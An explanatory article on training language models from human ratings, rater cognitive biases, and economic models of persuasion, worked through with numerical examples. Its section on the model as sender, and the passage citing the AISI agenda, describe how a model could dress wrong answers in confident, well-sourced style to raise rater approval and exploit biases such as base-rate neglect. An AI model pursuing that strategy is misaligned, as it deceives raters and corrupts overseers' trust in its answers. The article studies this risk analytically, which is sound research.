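# Training AI on ratings from people with systematic cognitive biases

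## How human ratings train a model, and how economists model persuasion

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers of AI language models often rely on people's judgment. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer gathers many thousands of these choices and adjusts the model until it produces the kind of answer that raters prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which became famous when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

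Some of the mistakes raters make are predictable, and psychologists call these patterns cognitive biases. People rely too heavily on a first number or impression, overestimate how well the evidence supports their own opinion, skim when they are short of time, and count the same piece of evidence twice when they get it from two sources. Random errors tend to cancel out when ratings are averaged, but averaging does not remove an error that most raters make in the same direction. Training can then reward a model for answers that exploit that error.

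Economists have studied a similar problem in their theory of persuasion, in which one party chooses what information another will see, hoping to bring about a particular decision. They have since extended the theory to audiences who reason badly. Applying it to raters requires some knowledge of how training works and of what persuasion can achieve with someone who makes no mistakes.

### From comparisons to a trained model

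A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, most of it from the web. At that point it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with text about state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. A model with further training answered in two sentences.

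RLHF is part of that further training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the classic three-stage recipe. Lambert gives the rough size of each stage.

1. The developers train the model on about ten thousand example answers, mostly written by people, so that it takes up the habit of answering.
2. They collect comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
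3. The language model writes answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

To gather comparisons faster, the OpenAI team showed each rater between four and nine answers at a time and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. Raters rank answers in the second stage. In the third, the reward model scores answers in their place, so a limited number of human choices can guide much more training.

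Turning choices into numbers requires some assumption about how a rater chooses. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a reward r, multiplied by a constant β, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

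The constant β, called the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the rater's choice follows the difference in reward. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, the rater picks A half the time when β = 0, about 73% of the time when β = 1, and about 95% when β = 3. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change these percentages. Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, because a careful rater facing a small difference can produce the same percentages as a careless rater facing a large one. The standard version of the formula, which Lambert uses, therefore leaves β out, in effect setting it to 1.

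Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training procedure uses the formula to compute the probability of the rater's choice, takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss, and adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. If the reward model scores the rater's preferred response two points above the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores that response two points below, the loss is 2.13. If 80 raters out of 100 prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points in A's favour.

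The last stage then pursues two aims at once:

maximize (average reward) − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one takes the answers that the trained model now gives, compares the probability of each under the trained model with its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as the model comes to favour answers it would once have found unlikely. The penalty strength λ sets the price of this movement, and a lower λ allows more optimization. (Lambert and much of the technical literature write β for this quantity too, an unlucky clash with the β of the rater formula.)

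The penalty exists because the reward model is only a stand-in for human raters. It was trained on comparisons between answers of a certain kind, and its scores become less trustworthy as the language model's answers move away from that kind. The OpenAI team applied the penalty at every token (a word or word fragment) to limit what they called over-optimization of the reward model. The penalty discourages large changes to the language model, whether they make its answers better or only make them score better.

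### True quality, the rater's judgment and the reward model's score

It is easy to speak of "the reward" as though it were one thing. Three quantities are in play, and they can disagree.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), assumes that a model's outputs have a true quality that someone could in principle establish, such as whether code runs, even if it isn't apparent at the time. AISI lists many reasons why raters' preferences may depart from true quality, including limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs and systematic cognitive biases. A reward model then predicts what raters will prefer, and the training algorithm receives only this prediction, not the preferences themselves or the true quality.

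Suppose one short program is plain and handles an unusual input correctly, while another has tidy comments but crashes on that input. The plain program has higher true quality, as anyone could confirm by running both. If 80% of raters read the code without running it and choose the tidy program, a reward model that fits well scores the tidy program 1.39 points higher.

Two different errors could have occurred here. The reward model might have predicted raters' preferences incorrectly, perhaps because it was trained on few programs of this sort. More comparisons or a larger reward model would help with that, but neither would correct the raters' own mistake. With ten times as many raters of the same kind, the estimate of 1.39 would be more precise but still in the wrong direction.

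The Bradley–Terry formula accounts for random error in ratings but not for systematic bias. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, it can describe a noisy or unreliable labeler. A rater with a low β makes frequent mistakes but still picks the higher-reward answer more than half the time, so the right order emerges with enough ratings. But if most raters prefer the worse answer, the fitting procedure assigns that answer the higher reward. The survey calls the learned reward a surrogate for the true one and adds that practitioners tacitly assume both would lead to the same best behaviour. Systematic error in the ratings is one way that assumption can fail.

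### Where the training signal comes from now

Human choices now supply only part of the training signal, and in some parts of training they supply none. For mathematics and much of programming, developers automatically check whether the answer matches a known result or the code passes its tests. This approach was named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in late 2024 and spread with R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1's training still ended with a stage that combined automatic checks with reward models for general preferences. When a task has no checkable answer, another AI model often compares the responses, using written principles or a list of criteria written for that prompt.

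Cost explains a good part of the shift. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgment in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI judgment less than a cent. He reports that companies still use human data and often regard it as a major technical advantage. Some of the research he reviews favours giving most comparisons to AI judges and the difficult ones to people. If that became general practice, human raters would spend their time on the cases where their judgment is most likely to fail.

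The companies' documents confirm that people are still involved but don't show how much they contribute. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The card gives no figures for this work. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a form required by the EU's AI Act, lists conversations from ChatGPT users, synthetic data from the company's earlier models, and material made with experienced professionals. The form covers where data came from, so the summary doesn't show who or what graded the model's outputs.

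Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. This may well be right as a comparison between the two sources, but low bias does not mean no bias, and the AISI agenda treats systematic human error as a problem to be solved.

### Persuading a judge who reasons correctly

The economic half of the story begins with Bayes' rule, which states how a belief should change in the light of new evidence. For a judge who wonders whether a defendant is guilty and receives some message about the case, the rule is

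P(guilty | message) = P(message | guilty) × P(guilty) / P(message)

P(guilty) is the prior, the judge's belief before the message arrives, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the belief afterwards. The judge's belief in guilt rises to the extent that the message is more likely when the defendant is guilty than when he is innocent.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a person who follows this rule can still be manipulated, even if she knows that the other side has chosen the evidence to suit itself. In the model, a sender chooses what information to produce, and a receiver sees the result and acts. Neither knows the state, which is the fact that matters to the decision, and both hold the same prior about it. The sender picks a signal, a rule that sets how likely each message is in each state. The receiver knows which signal the sender picked, sees the message,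 updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action that is best for her given her new belief.

In the leading example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. Both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gains 1 from a just verdict and nothing from an unjust one, so she convicts when her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and in the model she then convicts.) The prosecutor gains 1 from every conviction, whether or not it is just. He chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask the expert witness. The law requires him to report the full outcome, whatever it is.

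With no investigation, the judge stays at 0.3 and acquits everybody. With a perfect investigation she convicts the guilty and nobody else, for a conviction rate of 30%. The prosecutor can double that. His best investigation has two possible outcomes, "guilty" and "innocent", with these probabilities:

| | outcome "innocent" | outcome "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| defendant is innocent | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| defendant is guilty | 0 | 1 |

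Suppose there are 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. The investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 people are guilty, so the judge's posterior is exactly 0.5, and she convicts them all. The other 40 are certainly innocent, so she acquits them. She convicts 60% of defendants without making an error, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

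The prosecutor cannot get more convictions than this. If his test implicated one more innocent person, the group would hold 30 guilty people among 61, the posterior probability of guilt would fall below one half, and the judge would acquit all of them. He also wants no guilty defendants among the other 40, because moving one into the implicated group would add a conviction and make the judge more willing to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both features hold generally under mild conditions. The receiver is certain she is right when she takes the action the sender likes least, and she is only just willing to act when she does what he wants.

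The judge reaches the just verdict in 70 cases out of 100, namely the 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions. She would also have been right in 70 if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. The investigation contains real information, but its design leaves her no better off.

### Why the beliefs must average out, and how to find the best signal

The judge's belief that the defendant is guilty ends up at 0 with probability 0.4 and at 0.5 with probability 0.6, so its average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior. The average always equals the prior because an investigation sorts defendants into groups without changing how many are guilty. In symbols, P(message) × P(guilty | message) is the probability that the message appears and the defendant is guilty, and these probabilities sum to P(guilty) over all messages. A prosecutor can therefore make the judge more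 suspicious of some defendants only if she becomes less suspicious of others.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that the sender can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. In each state, the signal must lead to a given posterior with a probability equal to the posterior probability of that state, times the overall probability of arriving at that posterior, divided by the prior probability of the state. For an innocent defendant and the posterior of 0.5, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, the figure in the table. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, which extends the model to receivers who reason wrongly, De Clippel and Zhang (2020) stress how much this result simplifies the sender's problem. The sender can search among sets of posteriors with the right average instead of among all possible investigations.

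That search can be shown on a graph with the judge's belief in guilt on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. A signal that leads to two posteriors corresponds to two points on this payoff curve, and its average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior. For the perfect investigation, the line joins the points at beliefs 0 and 1, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.3. For the prosecutor's best investigation, the line joins the points at beliefs 0 and 0.5, where the payoff jumps to 1, so it is steeper and its height at the prior is 0.6.

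Repeating this for every possible prior and keeping the greatest height each time gives the smallest concave curve that nowhere falls below the payoff curve. A concave curve never bends upward, so this one lies over the graph like a sheet pulled tight. Its height at a given prior is the highest average payoff the sender can achieve. In the example, the height is twice the prior until it reaches 1 at a prior of 0.5, and then it stays level. With a prior of 0.1, the prosecutor could get 20% of defendants convicted. With a prior of 0.5 or above, he needs no investigation because the judge convicts without one.

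The shape of the payoff curve therefore determines how much a sender should reveal. He should reveal nothing if the curve is concave and everything if it is convex. If it is a straight line, what he reveals makes no difference, because his average payoff depends only on the average belief, which he cannot change. The prosecutor gains because the judge's verdict changes abruptly at a threshold, and he loses nothing by letting her belief fall from just below that threshold to zero.

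All of this assumes that the sender commits to an investigation before he knows the result, and that he cannot alter or hide that result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases where it roughly holds, such as the American rule that prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused, or the public registration of clinical trials before they enrol anyone. They also show that a sender who can commit in this way gains at least as much as he would in any other communication game between the same two parties. The height of the concave curve is therefore an upper limit on what persuasion can achieve when the receiver reasons correctly.

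### The model as sender

In training, the model is the sender and the rater is the receiver. The state is the quality of the answer or, in the simplest case, whether it is correct. The message is the answer as the rater sees it, including its arguments, its sources and how confident it sounds. The signal is how likely the model is to write each kind of answer when it is right and when it is wrong. The rater's approval corresponds to a guilty verdict.

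The prosecutor's numbers also work for a model and a rater. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of hard questions correctly, and a rater who knows this approves any answer that is at least as likely to be right as wrong. The model writes all its correct answers and three sevenths of its wrong ones in the same confident, well-sourced style, and writes the rest in a way that reveals they are wrong. The rater then approves 60% of the answers. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the rater approves, is 43%, even though no cognitive bias is involved.

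The form of the rating matters here, as it did in the courtroom, because yes-or-no approval creates the kind of threshold that the prosecutor exploited. If the rater had instead reported a probability that each answer was correct, and training had rewarded the average report, the payoff curve would have been a straight line. The average would then have stayed at 0.3 under any style of writing, and the model could have raised it only by being right more often.

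The UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda draws the same parallel, proposing the Kamenica–Gentzkow model as a tool for studying what a misaligned AI would choose to reveal to people it wanted to manipulate. It also notes that the sender's aims are fixed in the usual economic setting, whereas training can change an AI sender's aims in response to its earlier behavior. Finding out whether training pushes a model toward the signal that a calculating sender would pick requires experiments, not just algebra. The 60% ceiling and the rule that beliefs average to the prior both depend on the rater applying Bayes' rule without error.

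## Persuading someone who misapplies Bayes' rule

Someone who misapplies Bayes' rule can be easier or harder to persuade than someone who applies it correctly, depending on which mistake she makes and what decision she faces. For example, a judge who never changes her mind and a judge who believes whatever she hears both violate Bayes' rule, but the first is the worst audience a prosecutor could have and the second is the best.

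De Clippel and Zhang (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2022) worked out the consequences of a large class of mistakes in applying Bayes' rule. They change only one part of the Kamenica–Gentzkow model, which is how the receiver forms a belief from the message. The sender still reasons correctly and commits to a signal, and the receiver still knows which signal he chose and takes the action that looks best to her.

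### Turning the correct belief into the mistaken one

With many reasoning errors, the receiver's final belief depends only on her prior and the correct posterior. In these cases, a distortion function, D, converts the correct posterior into the one she holds. If she is 50% sure of guilt whenever the evidence warrants 40%, then D(0.4) = 0.5, regardless of which investigation produced the evidence.

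De Clippel and Zhang prove that an updating rule has a distortion function if and only if the receiver reacts identically to any two messages with the same relative likelihoods across the states. Suppose one forensic test comes back positive for every guilty defendant and three sevenths of innocent ones, while another comes back positive for 70% of the guilty and 30% of the innocent. In both cases a positive result is 7/3 times as likely under guilt as under innocence, and from a prior of 0.3 both justify a posterior of 0.5. The receiver's belief must not depend on the name of the test or on the other results it could have produced. For a given prior, Bayes' rule pairs relative likelihoods one-to-one with correct posteriors, so a belief that depends only on the relative likelihoods depends only on the correct posterior.

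In *Coarse Bayesian Updating*, Jakobsen (2025) adopts the same condition as an axiom for a reasoner who divides the possible beliefs into cells and settles on one representative belief for each cell. A rater who can only think "surely wrong", "could go either way" or "surely right" reasons this way. Her distortion function can't be inverted, because many correct posteriors lead her to the same belief.

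Some errors have no distortion function, meaning that the correct posterior does not determine the person's mistaken belief. One example is a person who reads a two-part report, forms a belief from each part separately and averages the two. De Clippel and Zhang construct a family of reports in which the correct belief after one particular pair of findings is always 1/2. The averaging reader's belief after that pair ranges from 3/5 to 2/3, depending on how the two parts of the report are related, and no function of the correct posterior can give both values. Correlation neglect has no distortion function either.

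When a distortion function does exist, only the payoff curve changes in the graph used to solve the prosecutor's problem. The horizontal axis still shows the correct posterior, but the curve now shows what the sender gets when the receiver acts on her distorted belief. Correct posteriors still average to the prior, however the receiver interprets the evidence, so the smallest concave curve on or above the payoff curve still gives the most a sender can achieve with a signal. In the prosecutor's case, the judge's own beliefs no longer have to average to 0.3, which can help or hurt him.

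### Two families of mistakes

The affine rule mixes the correct posterior with a fixed belief:

belief held = w × (correct posterior) + (1 − w) × (fixed belief)

Here w is the weight on evidence, equal to 1 for a correct reasoner. If the fixed belief is the prior, the receiver moves in the right direction but not far enough, a habit known as conservatism. If it puts all its weight on the state she already thinks more likely, the rule becomes a simple model of confirmation bias. A fixed belief that differs from the prior has an odd consequence: a message with no information in it can still change her mind. (The section on anchoring puts numbers on the pull toward a prior or an anchor.)

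Economists more often use a rule that David Grether proposed in 1980:

posterior ∝ likelihood^b × prior^a

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side, computed for each state, still needs rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. With two states it is easier to work in odds:

odds held = (likelihood ratio)^b × (prior odds)^a

Setting both exponents to 1 gives Bayes' rule. A prior exponent a below 1 produces base-rate neglect, in which the receiver gives too little weight to how common guilt was before any evidence arrived. If a is above 1, she gives the prior too much weight. She under-reacts to evidence when the evidence exponent b is below 1 and over-reacts when it is above 1.

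If b is above zero, a message that could never occur if the defendant were innocent makes the judge certain of guilt under Grether's rule. But under the affine rule, no evidence makes her certain if w is below 1 and the fixed belief leaves some doubt.

### The prosecutor's conviction rate under each mistake

The prosecutor's best investigation keeps its old shape. It implicates every guilty defendant and some share q of the innocent, so the result "guilty" is 1/q times as likely under guilt as under innocence. The prior odds of guilt are 0.3/0.7 = 3/7, and the judge convicts when the odds she holds reach 1. The largest q she will tolerate solves

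(1/q)^b × (3/7)^a = 1

which gives q = (3/7)^(a/b). The conviction rate is the 30% who are guilty plus that share of the 70% who are innocent:

conviction rate = 0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)^(a/b)

| Judge | a | b | innocent people convicted | conviction rate | just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reasons correctly | 1 | 1 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| neglects base rates | 1/2 | 1 | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| under-reacts to evidence | 1 | 1/2 | 18% | 43% | 87% |

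For the judge who neglects base rates, q is the square root of 3/7, or about 0.65. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor can now implicate 46 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones. Only about 40% of the people she convicts are guilty, though she believes half are. She decides 54 cases correctly, but would have decided 70 correctly by ignoring the investigation and acquitting everybody.

For the judge who under-reacts, q is (3/7)², or about 0.18. The prosecutor can get only 13 innocent people convicted, because this judge needs much stronger evidence to reach even odds. Of the 43 people the judge convicts, 70% are guilty. She decides 87 of 100 cases correctly, compared with 70 for the judge who reasons perfectly. Under-reaction works here like a stricter standard of proof that the prosecutor has to meet.

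The same figures apply to the rater whose model answers 30% of questions correctly. Her false positive rate corresponds to the column for innocent people convicted.

With a threshold of even odds, the verdict depends only on the ratio of the exponents. A judge who underweights the prior and the evidence equally, with a = b = 1/2, convicts 60% of defendants, the same as a correct reasoner. A judge who over-reacts to evidence, with a = 1 and b = 2, convicts 76%, the same as the one who neglects base rates, so we couldn't tell from conviction rates alone which of those two errors a judge was making.

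Base-rate neglect can also hurt the sender. It pulls the receiver's starting point toward even odds, which helps the sender only if the prior odds were below even. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and a rater approves only answers that she thinks are at least 80% likely to be right. If she reasons correctly, a calculating sender can get up to 87.5% of the answers approved. If a = 1/2, she gives the model too little credit for its general reliability, and he can get at most about 81% approved.

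All these figures assume that the sender knows the receiver's mistake and designs the signal around it. If the prosecutor used his original 60% investigation with the judge who under-reacts, a "guilty" result would raise her belief only to about 0.40, and she would acquit everyone. Human senders may not anticipate such errors well. *How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025) reports an experiment in which people expected new evidence to have no systematic effect on the beliefs of someone who shares their prior. That expectation is correct under Bayes' rule but often wrong for receivers who misapply it.

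### Why no mistake is always better for the sender

De Clippel and Zhang also find that a sender never prefers one kind of mistaken receiver to another in every possible decision problem if the two follow different rules with invertible distortion functions, meaning that different correct posteriors always lead to different beliefs. Bayes' rule also has an invertible distortion function, so for any other such rule, the sender would rather face a correct reasoner in at least one problem and the biased one in at least one other.

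In their example, a manager must decide whether to launch a venture and whether to put Abe or Bob in charge. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad. Abe gains 1 from running a good venture, loses 2 from running a bad one, and gets nothing if he isn't chosen. Bob would magnify both the gains and the losses, so the manager prefers him once she thinks the probability that the venture is good is above 0.8. Abe gathers the information, and he wants her to be confident enough to launch the venture but not so confident that she puts Bob in charge.

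If the manager reasons correctly, Abe's best study leaves her belief at 0.8 with probability 5/8 and at 0 otherwise. His average payoff is 5/8 × (0.8 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.25. Now suppose she under-reacts to the evidence, putting a weight of 0.9 on the correct posterior and 0.1 on her prior of one half. She reaches 0.8 only when the correct posterior is 5/6, so Abe can run a more accurate study without losing the job to Bob. The study leads to that posterior with probability 3/5, and his average payoff rises to 3/5 × (5/6 − 2 × 1/6) = 0.30.

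The general proof relies on the same gap between the receiver's belief and what is true. It starts with a belief that two receivers share even though their correct posteriors differ, then constructs a decision in which a receiver takes the action the sender cares about only when holding that belief. If the sender's payoff from the action depends on the state, the action can benefit him at one correct posterior and harm him at the other.

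Unlike Abe, who cares whether the venture is good, the prosecutor cares only about the verdict. De Clippel and Zhang show that a sender like the prosecutor never gains when the receiver puts more weight on her prior and less on the evidence. A model that is rewarded in training only for approval resembles the prosecutor in caring only about the receiver's decision. Base-rate neglect, however, can help or hurt even this kind of sender, as the example of the demanding rater showed.

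Jakobsen reaches a related conclusion about the receiver. The more biased she is, the more she can lose in the worst case compared with someone who reasons correctly. But less biased receivers aren't better off in every decision, so a bias can help a receiver in one setting and expose her to large losses in another.

### The buyer who gains from her own bias

De Clippel and Zhang's best example of a protective bias involves a firm selling to a single customer. The product's quality, meaning how well it suits her, is a number between 0 and 1 that neither side knows. She buys if she expects the quality to be at least the value of her alternative. The firm wants a sale whatever the quality, and it chooses what she can find out, perhaps through a trial version or a detailed advertisement.

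For example, suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and her alternative is worth 0.6. Without information she expects 0.5 and doesn't buy. The firm's best policy is to reveal only whether quality is above a cutoff, set as low as possible while still getting her to buy. If she reasons correctly, the cutoff is 0.2, because the average quality between 0.2 and 1 is 0.6. The firm sells 80% of the time, and she gets an average of 0.6, no better than if she had never looked at the product.

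Now suppose she is prejudiced against the brand. Her belief follows the affine rule, and the fixed belief expects a quality of only 0.3. The firm has to raise its cutoff to overcome the prejudice:

| weight on evidence (w) | cutoff | share of cases sold | buyer's actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.66 |
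| 0.4 | no sale possible | 0% | 0.60 |

At w = 0.6 she buys exactly when the product beats her alternative, which is the best anyone could do with full information. With a stronger prejudice she starts to miss good products, and eventually nothing the firm could reveal would persuade her. A bias in the product's favour only harms her. If a third of her belief came from a fixed expectation of 0.8, the firm could sell to her every time with an uninformative message, and her average payoff would fall to 0.5.

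The prejudice helps because the firm adapts to it. If the buyer with w = 0.6 could see the exact quality of every product, she would turn down everything below 0.8 and earn 0.66, less than the 0.68 an unbiased buyer would earn. Similarly, a rater's scepticism can raise the standard of the answers she sees if training adjusts the model to what she will accept, but on a fixed set of answers it just makes her reject good ones.

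### When a recommendation is too blunt

A sender facing someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly never needs to do more than recommend an action. This is a form of the revelation principle in economics. Suppose two messages both lead the judge to convict. If the prosecutor replaces both with "convict", the judge's new posterior is an average of the two old ones. Convicting was the judge's best choice at both, so it is still the best choice at the average.

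That argument can fail with a biased receiver. De Clippel and Zhang's counterexample uses three equally likely states and a receiver who over-reacts to evidence (a = 1 and b = 2). In a courtroom version, a defendant is equally likely to be the burglar, the lookout or innocent, and the judge convicts if she is at least 75% sure that he took part in the burglary. The investigation returns "burglar" for every burglar and half of the innocent defendants, and "lookout" for every lookout and the other half of the innocent defendants.

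After "burglar", the likelihoods are 1 for a burglar, 0 for a lookout and 1/2 for an innocent person. The judge in effect squares them, so her belief in guilt is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, and she convicts. The same happens after "lookout", so she convicts everyone. If the prosecutor merged both results into "guilty", every defendant would get that result. It would be uninformative, so her belief would stay at 2/3 and she would acquit. The correct posterior is 2/3 in every case, but she finds a specific accusation more convincing than a general one.

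With plain recommendations, the prosecutor could still get about 94% of these defendants convicted by clearing a few innocent people. A judge who reasoned correctly would convict at most 89%. The richer messages let the prosecutor get the remaining defendants, roughly 6%, convicted too.

With three or more states and an invertible distortion function, the principle holds only if the distortion maps straight lines of beliefs onto straight lines. Affine rules with w above zero do this, and so does Grether's rule when b = 1. For any other value of b, the principle fails in some problem. With two states, the principle holds if stronger evidence of guilt always leaves the judge more convinced of guilt, so richer messages couldn't have improved on the 76% and 43% figures. Even when the principle fails, the sender never needs more messages than there are states, as long as a distortion function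 exists and some signal is optimal.

### Noisy receivers and uncertain senders

The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly indifferent between her two verdicts, and a real judge might easily go the other way. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, study receivers who may pick any action that is almost as good as the best one. Let γ be the largest loss in expected payoff that the receiver will accept. They prove that the sender's best result differs from the classic one, in either direction, by at most

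γ / (prior probability of the rarest state × smallest payoff gap)

The payoff gap is the amount the receiver loses by taking a wrong action when she knows the state. For the judge, this gap is 1, and the rarest state is guilt, which has probability 0.3. If she tolerates a loss of 0.03, the prosecutor's best conviction rate must lie between 50% and 70%. A direct calculation narrows this range to between 58% and 62%.

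The proof alters the original signal so that, with a small probability, the sender ignores his plan and recommends whatever is best for the receiver in the actual state. This gives her a definite reason to follow the recommendation and lowers his payoff only a little. The theorem requires every action to be the only best choice in some state. Chen and Lin show that without this condition, a receiver who is always willing to take a different action can cut the sender's payoff from 1/2 to zero.

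A receiver whose posterior is slightly wrong loses little expected payoff, so the theorem also covers slightly biased receivers. It isn't useful for large biases. The judge who neglects base rates loses about 0.21 in expected payoff when she convicts at a correct posterior of 0.40, and the formula then allows a change of 70 percentage points in either direction.

Other work assumes a specific pattern of noise. In the quantal response model, the receiver's chance of choosing an action rises smoothly with its expected payoff. For a judge whose posterior is p, the chance of conviction is

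1 / (1 + exp(−β(2p − 1)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula for raters, with the difference in expected payoffs replacing the difference in reward. Feng, Ho and Tang analysed how to persuade such a receiver, and Chen and Lin's framework also covers this case. Tang and Ho (2021) derived the sender's best signal for this receiver in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*. The payoff curve is now S-shaped instead of a step, so the straight line from a belief of zero touches it at a belief above 0.5. The sender should aim for that higher belief and mislead less often.

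With β = 3.5, one of the values that Tang and Ho plot, the prosecutor should bring the judge's belief to about 0.70. He then gets 36% of defendants convicted, while his original investigation would get 31%. As the judge's decisions get noisier, his best conviction rate falls from 60% with a perfectly reliable judge to 44% at β = 10 and 36% at β = 3.5, then rises to 41% at β = 1 and 50% when she tosses a coin.

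A sender may also be unsure which bias he faces. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) tested for a range of updating biases in a laboratory and found all of them, in combinations that varied widely between people. De Clippel and Zhang show that the concave-curve method still works if the sender averages his payoff curve over the possible distortion functions. Suppose half of the judges neglect base rates and half under-react, with the exponents used earlier. An investigation that convinces only the judges who neglect base rates gets 38% of defendants convicted overall. One strong enough to convince both groups gets 43%, so the prosecutor should choose the stronger investigation. He should give up on convincing the judges who under-react only if more than about 57% of the judges neglect base rates.

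A more cautious sender can plan for the worst case, which De Clippel and Zhang call robust persuasion. If he knows only that the judge's belief will be within 0.05 of the correct one, he aims for a correct posterior of 0.55 and accepts a conviction rate of about 55%.

So far the receiver has known what signal the sender uses. Chen and Lin also consider a receiver who has to learn what each message means from experience, and she can be much easier to exploit. In their example, the receiver tries to guess whether the state is good or bad, the sender wants her to guess wrong, and both states are equally likely. If she knows the signal, she is wrong at most half the time. If she judges each message by its past record, the sender can alternate one message between good and bad states. Whenever that message has appeared more often in good states, the sender next uses it in a bad one. This raises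 the sender's success rate to 62.5%. A rater who has learned that careful-looking answers are usually right is in a similar position if further training changes when the model produces them.

### How people update in persuasion experiments

Tang and Ho tested their model on 400 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker answered 20 questions about two urns, X and Y, filled with red and blue balls in stated proportions. The computer picked an urn, drew a ball and showed its colour, and the worker guessed the urn for a bonus of three cents. The prior probability of urn X was 0.4 for 199 workers and 0.2 for the other 201. Tang and Ho adjusted the mix of balls so that, after a red ball, Bayes' rule gave the same eight posteriors, from 0.2 to 0.9, in both groups.

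Workers who followed Bayes' rule would have made the same choices in both groups at the same posterior, and if they also maximized their expected payoff, they would have switched abruptly from Y to X at a posterior of 0.5. Instead, the two groups chose differently at the same correct posterior, and the share choosing X rose gradually along an S-shaped curve. A model with noisy choices and an affine distortion predicted held-out data much better than one with correct reasoners, although both models allowed for some workers who guessed at random. The noisy model's squared error was 0.051 against 0.123 in the group with the lower prior, and 0.042 against 0.123 in the other. With the prior of 0.4, the signal that most often led workers to guess X produced a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7, whereas 0.5 would have been best against correct reasoners.

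Unlike those workers, the 224 receivers in Geng and Guan's *Disentangling Probabilistic and Strategic Errors* faced a human persuader who might try to mislead them. Each receiver played 20 rounds. In one version of the game, the persuader chose a pack in which either 60% or 20% of the boxes were red, and a plan for filling the boxes with red and blue balls. Balls always matched the colour of their box under a precise plan, and matched it 75% of the time under a vague one. The computer then drew a box from the pack and a ball from the box. The receiver saw the plan and the ball but not the pack, and decided whether to accept a trade that was good for her if the box was red and bad if it was blue. The persuader gained whenever she accepted.

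The receiver estimated the chance of a red box before learning anything, after seeing the plan, and after seeing the ball. Updating on the ball takes only probability, but updating on the plan takes some thought about the persuader's motives. A persuader with a good pack has reason to choose the precise plan, so a vague plan is bad news.

Across the four versions of the game, Geng and Guan estimated a prior exponent between 0.17 and 0.47 and an evidence exponent between 0.60 and 0.88, so receivers both neglected base rates and under-reacted to evidence. These errors push the prosecutor's conviction rate in opposite directions. For the median receiver, with exponents of roughly 0.3 and 0.77, base-rate neglect would have the larger effect, and the earlier formula gives a conviction rate of about 80%. Exponents estimated from coloured boxes may not carry over to trials or to the rating of answers,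 but they suggest that base-rate neglect is the bigger concern in the prosecutor example.

Receivers' decisions clearly show the strategic error. A receiver who thought about the persuader's motives would always reject the trade after a vague plan and a red ball. In a follow-up experiment that asked for decisions without estimates, receivers accepted it between 52% and 70% of the time. The median receiver in the main experiment scored 0.87 on a scale where 0 means drawing the right conclusion from the persuader's choice of plan and 1 means drawing none.

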